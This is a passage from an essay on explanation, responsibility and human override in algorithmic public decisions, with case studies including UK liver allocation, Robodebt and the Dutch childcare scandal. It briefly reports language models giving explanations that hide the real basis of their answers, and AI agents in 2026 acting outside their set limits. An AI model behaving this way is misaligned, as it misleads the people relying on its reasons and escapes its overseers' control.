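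Susienka's argument applies most clearly to doctors and judges, who have duties to particular people and usually some time to think. She distinguishes these cases from others, such as autonomous weapons, where decisions are often urgent. Relief falls in between, because the agency has a duty to the village but only minutes to act. Susienka allows people to adopt a machine's recommendation if they know what it will mean for those affected and make it their own judgement. An official who checks the plan, phones the village and defends the decision in her own name does much of what Susienka asks, even if the software ranked the places.

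### Who is owed an explanation?

The villager also needs information she can use. In 2021, Kate Vredenburgh argued that people have a right to explanation because they need to be able to look after their own interests within the institutions that govern them. That requires knowing the rules well enough to plan ahead and challenge mistakes. For example, a village that knows its headcount affects the decision can send in a new one before the rains.

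In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar argues that officials owe explanations mainly to the whole political community. He starts from power, which he defines as the ability to shape the lives of people who can't do the same in return. Except in extreme cases, he argues, good aims aren't enough to justify this power. The powerful must also follow proper rules and have authorisation from the people they govern, and nobody can tell whether these conditions are met unless the powerful can explain how they decide.

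Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 1,000 residents at random as litter constables. The town tells only those chosen and keeps no record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish but can't prove he is a constable. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him any authority, because authority depends partly on people being able to recognise it. Similarly, a relief board that secretly chose k would have trouble claiming that the district had authorised its choice.

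On this view, taxpayers who live far from the flood can also ask how the agency ranks places. The agency must be able to explain to any reasonably competent citizen how it decides, but it doesn't have to explain every delivery as it happens, which would be impossible in an emergency.

One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation when lives are at stake. Most patients would choose a mysterious treatment that works over an inferior one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine has randomised trials, doctors whom patients have reason to trust, and interests that doctor and patient share. Many government uses of AI have none of these. A well-tested flood forecast is fairly similar to the medical case, but the choice of the truck's route isn't, because the village and the town want different things. Lazar accepts that extremely important goals can sometimes override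 the need for legitimacy. An agency might therefore be right to use an unexplained system in the first hours of a disaster if it saved many more lives, but the agency would still have to work out an explanation afterwards.

Another objection is that people who know the rules will cheat, for example by inflating their headcounts. Lazar suggests that officials can explain some systems privately to the public's representatives. A relief agency could instead publish its formula and check the headcounts.

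In 2018, Reuben Binns drew on the idea of public reason to ask what sort of reasons such explanations should contain. He argued that people who use an algorithm to make decisions should be able to defend its results by standards that all reasonable people could accept, despite their different moral and religious views. Lazar cares more that the reasons are on the public record, so that people can object to them. That seems the more useful requirement for k, since reasonable people could accept many values of k but can only challenge the agency's choice if they know what it is.

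### When nobody seems to be responsible

If the plan ends in disaster, the villagers will want to know who is responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn can create a responsibility gap, where no person can fairly be held to account for a harm. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only as far as they can predict and control it, and neither the maker nor the user can fully predict a machine that changes its behaviour as it learns. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. The programmer may have warned about the risk, the commander couldn't foresee the particular strike, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because somebody must be able to answer for deaths in war. Razmetaeva and Satokhina (2022), in *AI-Based Decisions*, raise the same worry about law, where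 they think AI makes it next to impossible to identify the culprit.

The best reply is that a person who uses an unpredictable machine chose to take that risk. A dog's owner answers for its bite even though she didn't choose the victim. An agency can also accept liability before it switches a system on, so that victims get compensation without proving fault. This won't satisfy everyone who wants a particular person to blame, but careful human decisions also sometimes lead to deaths that are nobody's fault.

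The difficulty with the coordinator's system is more that many people share the responsibility. One person chose k, another entered the headcount and a third bought the software. Lazar wants explanations to show what each person did in reaching a decision and who authorised them to do it. Without such a record, blame may fall on whoever was closest. Susienka quotes a 2019 report by Karen Yeung warning that people who supervise machines can become "moral crumple zones" that absorb the blame for systems they only partly control. Naming the coordinator as the responsible official is therefore fair only if she had the time, information and power to decide differently.

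### Explanations that justify and explanations that describe

An official can explain a machine's decision by stating its rule, listing the factors that mattered most, or saying what would have changed the result. In the one-truck example, the rule is to minimise total deprivation cost, with the cost of another hour without water doubling about every 14 hours. The number of people arguably mattered most, since the village would have come first if the town, too, had only 60 people. The village would also have come first with at least 204 people, or if it had already gone 65 hours without water instead of 40.

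None of these explanations justifies the decision by itself. "Your religion counted against you" could be an accurate account of which factors mattered, and it would show the decision was unjust. The rule comes closest, because people can argue about whether it is a good one, but someone still has to argue that it is. A statement of what would have changed the result is most useful for contesting a decision. A villager told the figure of 204 knows it is worth counting everyone sheltering in the school.

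Such statements can also mislead by omission. An official who mentions only the headcount encourages the villagers to argue about numbers, when they might have objected to k had they known about it. Lazar suggests that the statements are better used to test whether a system treats similar cases alike. The agency could keep every relevant fact the same, change only the number of phone calls from the village, and see whether the ranking changes.

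All this is fairly easy with a formula that people wrote. With a neural network, engineers often can't state the rule, so they may build a simpler model that imitates the network and use it as the explanation. Suppose a network ranks 100 places, and the rule "larger places first" correctly predicts where it puts 95 of them. For the other five, the explanation is wrong, and the village may be one of the five. Even for the 95, the network may have relied on the number of phone calls, which happens to be higher in larger places. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that an explanation that perfectly matched the original model would make that model unnecessary, and that when the stakes are high, people should use models they can understand from the start.

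Explanations like these can hide serious faults. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built programs that discriminated by race but made two popular explanation tools attribute their decisions to harmless factors. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Conversely, DeVita cites a finding that GPT-4 often gave flawed clinical reasons for correct answers. These language models are older, and newer ones may give more faithful explanations, but an agency would have to test that before relying on them.

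People also invent reasons after the fact, as Haidt's participants did when they kept condemning the brother and sister. Lazar denies that human decisions are generally like this. He adds that an institution can explain a decision without examining anyone's private motives, by showing which procedure it followed, what evidence it used and whether it treated similar cases alike. An agency with an opaque model can do some of this by experimenting on the model itself rather than on an imitation. If it doubles the village's phone calls in the input data and the village moves up the list, the villagers learn that the number of calls affects how the model ranks them.

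## What happened when public bodies relied on machine decisions?

Public bodies have used software to help decide who gets a liver transplant, a cash payment or a carer's visit. Some of the people it ranked low have asked the same questions as the villagers in the invented flood example. The best-documented cases are mostly failures, because governments hold inquiries into those. They help explain how reliance on a machine goes wrong, but are poor evidence of how often it does.

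### Who gets the next liver

In 2023 about 700 people in the UK were waiting for a liver, and 69 had died on the list the year before, according to BBC News, in *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. Until March 2018, a donated liver usually went to a transplant centre serving the donor's area, and the centre gave it to the patient who seemed to need it most. NHS Blood and Transplant, the health service body that runs organ donation, then introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme. It ranks most patients across the country by a Transplant Benefit Score:

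score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without it

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* set out to gain more years of life from the available livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. The formula scores each patient using 21 facts about the patient, such as age and type of disease, and seven about the donor. The score counts only the next five years. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

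The score doesn't decide who gets every liver. People who will die very soon without a transplant come first, in order of waiting time. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* explains that livers from donors whose hearts have stopped still go to a centre, which chooses the patient. Of the livers that reach the non-urgent list, a lottery sets aside about a tenth for people with "variant syndromes", such as intractable itching, which can ruin a person's life without making death likely.

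Surgeons can turn down a liver on a patient's behalf. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records one patient who had 34 offers. But surgeons couldn't use their judgement to move someone up the ranking. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2023 that doctors had no power to override the score and patients had no way to appeal, as Narayanan, Wang and colleagues recount in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

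The newspaper followed Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, who learned by accident that a score would determine when she got a liver. When she asked the health service to explain the score, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She then found an online calculator that the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison had built with his team, and saw how much her age counted against her.

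Young adults do badly because of the five-year limit. Suppose (with invented figures) that a 62-year-old would live one year without a transplant and 15 with one, while a 30-year-old would live three years without and 35 with. A transplant gives the older patient 14 extra years and the younger one 32. But if the formula counts only the first five years and allows for some deaths after surgery, each patient's expected survival with a transplant comes to about 4.5 years. By that count, the older patient gains 3.5 years and the younger one 1.5, so the older patient goes first.

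Predictions for real patients follow this pattern. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, quotes modelling based on about 1,800 people assessed in Edinburgh. The people aged 60 or over and those aged 25 to 49 had equally severe liver disease. The formula predicted that the older group would survive 263 days without a transplant and the younger group 861. With a transplant, the predictions were almost the same, at 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger. The median score was 1,317 for the older group and 706 for the younger.

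A patient group had warned officials in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that a five-year limit would underestimate what younger patients stood to gain. The designers chose five years because they had good data for only that long.

The gap in waiting times between younger and older patients then grew. Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. By 2023 they waited 156 days longer. The transplant surgeon Nigel Heaton told BBC News that his younger patients might not die immediately but deteriorated while they waited, which put the eventual transplant at risk. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, no matter how ill they were. His claim goes further than the Edinburgh modelling, in which many younger patients had to be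 extremely ill before an offer became likely.

NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it has to prevent deaths on the waiting list. Its chief nurse, Olive McGowan, told the BBC that the service must "transplant those who are most in need". Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, said that any change in favour of one group would disadvantage another. If a younger patient can safely wait and an older one can't, there is a good case for helping the older one first.

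But this argument supports ranking people by urgency, and officials had presented the score as a measure of benefit. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the formula predicts most groups will live for about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant, so scores differ mainly because of how long people are predicted to live without one. The scheme therefore ranked patients mostly by need, although its designers had justified it partly by its ability to predict survival after surgery.

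It's also uncertain whether younger patients can wait as long as the formula expects. The designers estimated survival without a transplant from people on the waiting list, but many of the sickest had already received livers and left the list. Nobody saw how long those patients would have lived without a transplant. This is the selective labels problem again, and it may make waiting look safer than it is.

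### What the liver scheme's record shows

The formula also predicted that, all else being equal, patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than patients without it, which any liver doctor would have doubted. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) reported this in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. The designers had fitted separate models for the two groups, so the fault wasn't obvious from either set of weights and showed up only when researchers ran simulated patients through both models. According to Narayanan and colleagues, patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score in its first three years. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates in October 2022.

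The scheme probably saved lives at first. Allen, Taylor and colleagues found in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years, while survival after transplant was no worse. Before the launch, they had used past records to simulate different ways of ranking patients, and ranking by the difference between need and expected survival after surgery performed better than ranking by either alone.

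Later figures are less impressive. In the years before the scheme, 10 to 11 percent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since the scheme began, the figure has varied between 6 and 12 percent. The pandemic disrupted transplants during this period, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that some of the early gain came from sharing livers nationally, which a simpler formula could also have done.

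These figures don't measure how people live while they wait. In the seven patient organisations' statement, one patient who waited more than three years was too ill by the second year to do anything but nap on the sofa. Another described itching that made sleep almost impossible. The organisations asked NHS Blood and Transplant to take quality of life into account, review the weight given to age and explain the calculation openly.

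Their first request needs care. Counting how badly people live while they wait would move a patient with constant itching up the list, but counting how well people would live afterwards might move a disabled patient down, because the formula would calculate a smaller benefit. Narayanan and colleagues warn that health systems can disadvantage disabled patients in this way when they adjust years of life for quality.

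NHS Blood and Transplant set up a review of the scheme. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to a draft of the review in September 2025, describes recommendations that would address many of the complaints. The formula would no longer use age as an unadjusted variable, patients and doctors would get a tool to calculate scores, and patients could appeal. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease often diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties. It wants centres to keep choosing who gets livers from donors whose hearts have stopped until a new system has proved fair, because doctors have used that freedom to help patients whom the score disadvantaged.

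The charity also complained that officials had agreed to some changes more than five years earlier and still hadn't made them. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work of implementing it. Rowe appears to be the co-author of the *Lancet* letter.

The harms in this case have different causes. The age gap follows from a choice about what to count, which a committee could have made without a computer. The cancer result came from a statistical fault. There was also an ordinary software mistake in September 2019, when an update for other organs accidentally introduced an untested change that altered which patients appeared on the ranked list. Staff removed that change after eight days, but the statistical fault took more than four years to fix, and the choice about age was still in the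 formula when the review ended.

### Software in disasters

One Concern, a company founded at Stanford University, sold software that predicts earthquake damage. The company advertised that within 15 minutes of a quake, the software could map the predicted damage block by block with 85 percent accuracy, so that a city would know where to send rescuers. The city's emergency managers would decide whether to follow the map.

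In 2019 Sheri Fink reported in the *New York Times* that T.J. McDonald, who worked in Seattle's emergency management office, had noticed a large Costco greyed out in the system's simulation of an earthquake. The software had made no prediction for the store, so rescuers who relied on the map might not have gone there, even if it had collapsed full of shoppers. The company acknowledged that its calculations relied largely on residential census data and had missed many commercial areas.

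Nobody came to harm, because McDonald spotted the gap in a simulation. He noticed it because he knew the city and knew that shops are full in the daytime. An official from elsewhere might have taken grey to mean undamaged. A system with this kind of error could also score high on accuracy if the test counted only the blocks with predictions.

GANNET, a system from the non-profit Data Friendly Space, made a different kind of mistake in Myanmar. It uses a language model to summarise crisis reports for aid agencies. *Beyond the algorithm*, by Mahanta and Johnson, gives Data Friendly Space's account of what happened after the earthquake of March 2025. GANNET automatically took in government propaganda that was written and laid out like ordinary crisis reports, and the material reached its analysis. The Myanmar Information Management Unit, which collects and checks information for aid groups,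 noticed the propaganda during a manual review, and staff removed it from the analysis that agencies would use.

GANNET couldn't distinguish propaganda from honest reporting because it treated its sources as reliable. Restricting it to sources that people had chosen wasn't enough protection. It also cited a UNICEF appeal but took the information from a similar report about Cameroon, because the document was mislabelled. In the Palestinian territories, it combined Gaza and the West Bank, which hid how much worse conditions in Gaza were, until staff made it report on each governorate separately.

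GANNET doesn't choose who gets aid, but a false summary could still lead agencies to send aid to the wrong place. No outside inquiry has tested Data Friendly Space's account, and an organisation can describe only the errors it caught. Still, the account is specific about what went wrong, and the people who noticed the problem were able to have it corrected before the agencies acted.

The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, had similar problems with an assistant that answers questions from people in crisis. Annan (2026), in *I’m a humanitarian leader who’s all in on AI. Here’s why*, reports that staff in four countries scored its answers for six months before it was used with clients. The share of answers that passed rose from 52 to 77 percent. With nearly a quarter still failing, the organisation had a person check every reply and kept the most sensitive questions away from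 the model. Staff still said they worked about 70 percent faster.

### Cash aid in Togo

During the pandemic, the government of Togo wanted to send cash to its poorest rural people, but it had no register of who they were. It worked with the charity GiveDirectly and researchers, who used satellite images to find the 100 poorest cantons (small districts). The researchers then surveyed thousands of people by phone about their spending and trained a model to predict poverty from phone records, using patterns such as how often people called and how they used mobile data. The programme paid people in those cantons who, by the model's estimate, were living on less than $1.25 a day.

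An applicant had little chance of contesting the estimate. She might know she was poor, but she couldn't easily show that the estimate based on her calling patterns was wrong. People without a phone couldn't take part at all.

Officials would otherwise have chosen recipients by place or occupation, and in 2022 Emily Aiken and colleagues compared the methods' errors in *Nature*. The phone method wrongly excluded between 4 and 21 percent fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government had considered. For example, if a geographic method would have missed 60 of every 100 people who should have been paid, the phone method would have missed between 47 and 58. The phone method wrongly excluded between 9 and 35 percent more people than methods that use a full social register, which Togo didn't have.

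The phone model did better than the options available to the government that year, but worse than a proper register would have. It still missed many poor people. The team also checked whether the model made more mistakes about women or particular ethnic and religious groups than the alternatives did, and found no sign that it did. The researchers had helped design the method they were evaluating, but they published its failures as well as its gains, and a government with a register could use the same figures to argue against the model.

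### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency used a much simpler program to look for people it had overpaid. Between 2015 and 2019, the scheme known as Robodebt compared the yearly income in a person's tax record with the income they had reported to the agency each fortnight. Where the agency lacked details of someone's fortnightly earnings, the program divided the yearly figure evenly across fortnights.

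Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no income while she is on benefits. Her yearly income is $13,000, and the program spreads this evenly over the year, at $500 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule, her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $150 a fortnight. The program therefore calculates that the agency overpaid her by $175 a fortnight and sends her a debt notice for $2,275, although she owes nothing.

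She could object by finding payslips that might be several years old. If she couldn't find them, or never saw the letter, the averaged figure stood. The agency had previously done more of this checking itself, often by asking employers. The new scheme moved the work to the people least able to do it, and the agency treated their lack of evidence as evidence of a debt.

Many people saw that this was wrong. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging income would be unlawful unless the legislation changed. Colleen Taylor, who worked on these debts at the agency, warned senior officials about the errors in 2017. That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average wasn't enough to prove a debt. The government dealt with the individual cases and kept sending the letters, rather than challenge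 his decisions in a higher court, where it might have lost publicly.

The government had also counted on the scheme's savings in its budget, so an official who wanted to stop it would have had to explain the lost savings. The government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that a debt raised this way was invalid, and later agreed to refund what it had collected. By then, according to an opinion piece by Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, the government had pursued 433,000 people for A$1.7 billion. Mothers told a royal commission into the scheme that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In 2023 the commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

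The software worked as officials had designed it to. The calculation was easy to understand, and a clerk with a calculator would have produced the same false debts. Automation let the agency issue them far faster than its staff could have checked them.

### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh blame a "self-learning system" for wrongly accusing about 35,000 Dutch families of childcare-benefit fraud. The software played a part. From 2013 the tax authority used a model to give applications a risk score, and staff checked those with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials weren't told why an application had scored highly, so they had little basis for disagreeing with the model.

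Most of the damage happened after parents came under suspicion. The tax authority read the law to mean that parents who couldn't account for part of their own contribution to childcare lost the right to the whole benefit. A mother who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove a payment of €200 might have to return the full amount. Officials, rather than a machine, also chose to investigate whole childminding agencies at a time and stop payments to every parent who used one, on the working assumption that 80 percent of them were cheating.

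Parents objected and sent in their documents, sometimes repeatedly. Many went to court, but the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of more than 200 families. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, advised her superiors that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents, but they set her advice aside.

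A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and held ministers, officials, parliament and the courts responsible. The government resigned the following month. Families had lost homes and jobs. More than 2,000 of their children were taken into care, which Ramos and Stojmenova Duh attribute to the scandal. In 2022, Statistics Netherlands compared these families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had made removals more likely.

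If the authority had chosen families for checks by lottery, it would have avoided the discrimination in the risk score, but any parent with a missing receipt could still have faced ruin. If the law had been proportionate but the model just as biased, foreign parents would still have faced more checks than others, but they would have had to repay only a small amount for a small mistake.

### Home care in Arkansas

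Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas could use their judgement when assessing how many hours of help at home a disabled person needed. That year the state gave the decision to an algorithm. A nurse still visited and filled in a long questionnaire, but the algorithm used about 60 of the answers to put each person in a category, which determined their hours. Some people with cerebral palsy, quadriplegia or multiple sclerosis lost between 20 and 50 percent of their care.

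Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, had been getting 56 hours of home care a week. A computer program cut this to 32. The nurse who assessed her could see that her condition hadn't improved, but couldn't change the result. Dobbs and others could ask for a hearing, but nobody there could readily explain why the program had put them in a particular category.

A lawsuit that Legal Aid of Arkansas brought for several people exposed mistakes in the software. A contractor had installed a version that didn't account for problems caused by diabetes, and an error in how the program handled cerebral palsy had affected hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours of care. The state didn't notice these mistakes until lawyers questioned the people responsible for the system.

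In 2018 a state judge ordered Arkansas to stop using the method because officials had adopted it without giving the public proper notice or a chance to comment. Correct code would have given some people back their hours, but others would still have lost theirs because the state's policy was to replace nurses' discretion with fixed amounts. The state could defend its aim of treating similar people alike, since nurses' judgements vary, but it was much harder to defend a system that nobody could correct when two people with obviously different needs got the same hours.

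### A government run by agents

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to run half of its government services on AI agents within two years. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks as well as recommending them. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh quote the plan's description of AI as a partner that "analyzes, decides, executes, and improves in real time", and say this means it will act without human intervention. They call the plan reckless and object that the government will judge its ministries by how quickly they adopt AI.

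The deadline is in the spring of 2028, so the plan is only about a quarter of the way through its timetable. Even a service that has already switched over would have little evidence yet of how it treats people whose cases go wrong. In the Netherlands and Australia, it took years for the scale of the mistakes to become public. The potential harm will depend largely on which services the government chooses, since an agent that stops a pension could leave someone without food, while one that renews a parking permit can do little damage.

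In 2026, AI companies also reported that some of their own agents had acted outside the limits set for them. A government that lets agents carry out decisions therefore can't assume that they will stay within their instructions. It has to restrict which records and payments they can reach and be able to undo what they do, including actions that no official authorised.

### Why some systems helped and others harmed

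Complexity doesn't explain the difference. Togo's program was the hardest to understand and did some good, while Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic that was easy to check. A simple formula makes it easier for outsiders to show what is wrong, but after Carney did this for Robodebt, the government kept sending the letters.

The consequences of a mistake explain more. If Togo's model wrongly rejected someone, she missed a payment that she might not have received under the other available methods either. Robodebt, the Dutch tax authority and Arkansas took away money or care that people already depended on and left them to prove that they should have it back, so the same error rate does much more damage. On the liver transplant list, moving one patient up moves another down, so the health service can't avoid harm by being generous in doubtful cases.

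Someone also measured the better systems' errors before many people depended on them. The International Rescue Committee found that its assistant failed too often to work alone. Aiken and colleagues counted the people their method missed and compared the method with the alternatives. The liver scheme's designers also tested carefully, but they measured deaths and years of life and paid too little attention to who would wait longer, so their testing didn't protect patients from failures they hadn't thought to look for.

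In each of the harmful cases, somebody noticed the problem early. The patient group, Taylor, Palmen and the Arkansas nurses could see that the results were wrong, but none could change the rule. In the Myanmar case, the people who noticed the propaganda could directly reach staff with the power to remove it, and the staff did so. It also helped that nobody involved had much to lose by admitting the mistake. Data Friendly Space needed only a little time to remove a false report, whereas admitting that Robodebt was unlawful cost the Australian government well over a billion dollars.

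The earlier human systems also caused harm. Younger patients already waited longer for livers when doctors chose the recipients, and Dutch officials suspected whole groups of parents even without a risk score. Going back to the old method would have fixed the coding errors in Arkansas but left the Dutch repayment law unchanged. In the first two years of the liver scheme, going back would probably have meant more deaths on the waiting list.

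## When should a human be able to overrule the machine?

The nurses in Arkansas could see that a program had got a patient's hours of care wrong, but they had no power to change the result. Angelova and colleagues studied bail judges who could override their tool, and found that most did worse than the tool when they overrode it. An agency choosing between these arrangements needs to know how often people are right when they object, which the machine's overall accuracy doesn't show.

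### Counting the cases where people object

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 880 right, and officials object to 100 of them (the numbers are invented). Because each decision has only two possible answers, an official who objects is right whenever the system is wrong. If the officials are right in 60 of the 100 cases, overrides correct 60 mistakes and introduce 40, so the total of right decisions rises to 900. If they are right in only 30, overrides correct 30 mistakes and introduce 70, and the total falls to 840.

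The system is 88 percent accurate overall in both scenarios, but in the cases where people object, it is 40 percent accurate in the first scenario and 70 percent accurate in the second. An official who overrides a generally excellent system isn't necessarily reckless, because she may object mainly in the cases it gets wrong. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, overrides help whenever the objectors are right more than half the time.

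An agency needs to review a fair number of its officials' objections to tell whether they are reliable. If each objection has only a 50 percent chance of being right, there is about a 38 percent chance that at least six out of ten will be right, but only about a 3 percent chance that at least 60 out of 100 will be.

The agency can also sort the objections by reason. Suppose 40 of the 100 cite a specific fact the system lacked, such as a closed road, and 34 of those are right. The other 60 cite only a feeling, and 20 of those are right. Allowing every override adds 8 correct decisions, while allowing only those that cite a fact adds 28. Some agencies might find the opposite, since skilled people can't always explain what they have noticed.

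The answer can change when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. In the earlier flood example, the harm L of a flood without an evacuation is ten times the harm C of evacuating. Suppose that in all 100 cases, the system says to wait and the official wants to evacuate, and that she is right in 30. Her overrides reduce the number of correct decisions to 840, but they also reduce the harm from 300C, for 30 floods without an evacuation, to 100C, for 100 evacuations.

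Now suppose the system recommends evacuation in all 100 cases, the official wants to wait, and she is right in 60. Her overrides raise the number of correct decisions to 900. They save 100C by avoiding the evacuations, but leave people in the path of 40 floods, which do 400C of harm.

In general, an override reduces expected harm when

q × G > (1 − q) × H

where q is the chance that the objector is right, G is the harm she prevents if she is, and H is the harm she adds if she isn't. An official who wants to evacuate needs to be right only 10 percent of the time, while one who wants to cancel an evacuation needs to be right 90 percent of the time. An agency could therefore let any duty officer order an evacuation against the system's advice, but require much stronger evidence before she cancels one. If residents grow tired of false alarms, C rises and the two standards move closer together.

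None of this works for the coordinator's disagreement about k, because the agency has no correct answer against which to count her objections.

### Passing a case to someone who knows more

The calculation shows whether past overrides helped, but an agency also has to decide which new cases to hand to a person. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) models that choice. A "principal", such as the agency, sees a machine's prediction and either acts on it or delegates the decision to an "agent", such as the official on duty. The agent has private information but can't pass it on, so the principal benefits from it only by letting the agent decide. However, the agent may weigh mistakes differently from the principal.

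In the flood example, the agency evacuates when the chance of a flood is above 10 percent. Suppose the official is more cautious and evacuates above 2 percent. Between 2 and 10 percent, the two would disagree even if they knew exactly the same things. Xu proves that delegating is strictly better for the agency only if the official's information can move the probability to either side of this whole range:

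chance after reassuring news < both thresholds < chance after alarming news

Suppose a system estimates a 5 percent chance of a flood on each of 1,000 mornings, and 50 floods follow. Each morning an official phones a crew at the embankment, who report trouble on 200 mornings and give the all-clear on the other 800.

| | Reliable crew | Less reliable crew |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flood after a report of trouble | 20% | 13% |
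| Chance of a flood after an all-clear | 1.25% | 3% |
| Mornings on which the official evacuates | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harm if the agency follows the system and waits | 500C | 500C |
| Harm if the official decides | 300C | 1,000C |
| Harm if the agency decides after hearing the crew's report | 300C | 440C |

When the crew is reliable, the official does what the agency would do if it had heard the report. When the crew is less reliable, even an all-clear leaves the chance above her threshold, so she evacuates every morning and, by the agency's standards, doubles the harm. Her information is still useful in that case, as the last row shows. If she can enter the crew's report into the system, the agency gains more from that than from letting her decide.

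A better-informed official can also be a worse choice to make the decision. Suppose the system puts the chance of a flood at 1 percent, so the agency and the official would both wait. If the official then hears a rumour that raises the chance to 4 percent, she evacuates, although the agency would still wait if it heard the same rumour. Delegating to her would help again if she had a much better source, which could raise the chance to 20 percent or rule out a flood.

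Xu concludes that a blanket rule to keep a human in the loop can make decisions worse. Delegating to an official will do harm for some predictions unless she weighs mistakes exactly as the agency does or her information can settle the question for certain. The rule might still do more good than harm overall, but an agency would do better to delegate only some cases. Xu's example is a child-protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a high enough risk score automatically sends a report for investigation and a social worker decides the rest.

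The model may also explain why adding a person to a good algorithm often doesn't improve its decisions. Xu cites a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues in which doctors chose antidepressants no more accurately with an algorithm's help than without it, and less accurately than the algorithm alone in both cases.

Xu also finds that the principal can sometimes get better decisions by designing a less informative algorithm that steers a biased agent. This result is harder for a public body to use, because an agency that steered its own coordinator this way would struggle to explain its decisions honestly to the villagers. Xu acknowledges that users who notice may stop trusting the system.

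The model also takes the principal's aims as the standard. Colleen Taylor was a misaligned agent by this standard when she objected to Robodebt's false debts, because her aims differed from those of the Australian welfare agency. If the agency had used the model to decide whom to trust, it would have taken decisions away from her. The model is a good guide for an agency with sound aims, but it doesn't protect against bad ones.

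### How recommendations change incentives

Xu treats the machine's output as information, but an official also has to consider what will happen to her if she goes against it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who suffers an extra loss if she departs from a recommendation and turns out to be wrong. She may face an audit or a public backlash, or feel the mistake more keenly.

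Suppose the system recommends waiting, and the blame for a needless evacuation against its advice would feel to the official like a further harm of 2C. Her threshold for evacuating rises from 10 percent to

(C + 2C) / (L + 2C) = 25 percent

If she then learns that the embankment is leaking and puts the chance of a flood at 20 percent, she ought to evacuate, but she waits. She can also err in the other direction. Suppose the system recommends evacuating, and a flood after she cancelled the evacuation would feel like an extra loss of 10C. She then waits only when the chance of a flood is below C / (L + 10C), or 5 percent. If reassuring news leads her to put the chance at 7 percent, she will evacuate anyway. In both cases she ignores the private information that made it worth having a person there.

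McLaughlin and Spiess suggest giving recommendations less often if people are reluctant to defy them, and having the system output "don't know" when its answer is uncertain. The "don't know" option seems a good idea for a relief agency, since it makes clear to the official that the decision is hers.

Kentucky provides some evidence about incentives. From March 2011, the state's court officers used a checklist to rate each defendant's risk as low, moderate or high, and could give the rating to the judge by phone. In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate. The checklist stayed the same, so the recommendation gave judges almost no new information about a defendant. If judges used the recommendation only as information, their decisions should hardly have changed.

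In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used about 131,000 cases to compare defendants who got the new recommendation with high-risk defendants who didn't. Release without money bail rose by about 50 percent for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of that increase could have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk ratings, because the law also made them consider the ratings in every case. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the ratings about 80 percent of the time. After allowing for this, she found that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the cut-off.

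Albright also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. A judge could have learned almost nothing about them from a rating, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points. Judges could override the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", so effort probably wasn't what deterred them. Albright thinks the recommendation made leniency safer for judges, because they could blame the legislature if a released defendant caused trouble. Her results fit that explanation but don't prove it, since some judges may simply have thought they should respect the legislature's wishes.

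The recommendation was also a policy choice. About 90 percent of defendants qualified for lenient bail under the new cut-off, while judges had previously granted it to 32 percent. Legislators could have used the same risk scores to recommend harsher treatment.

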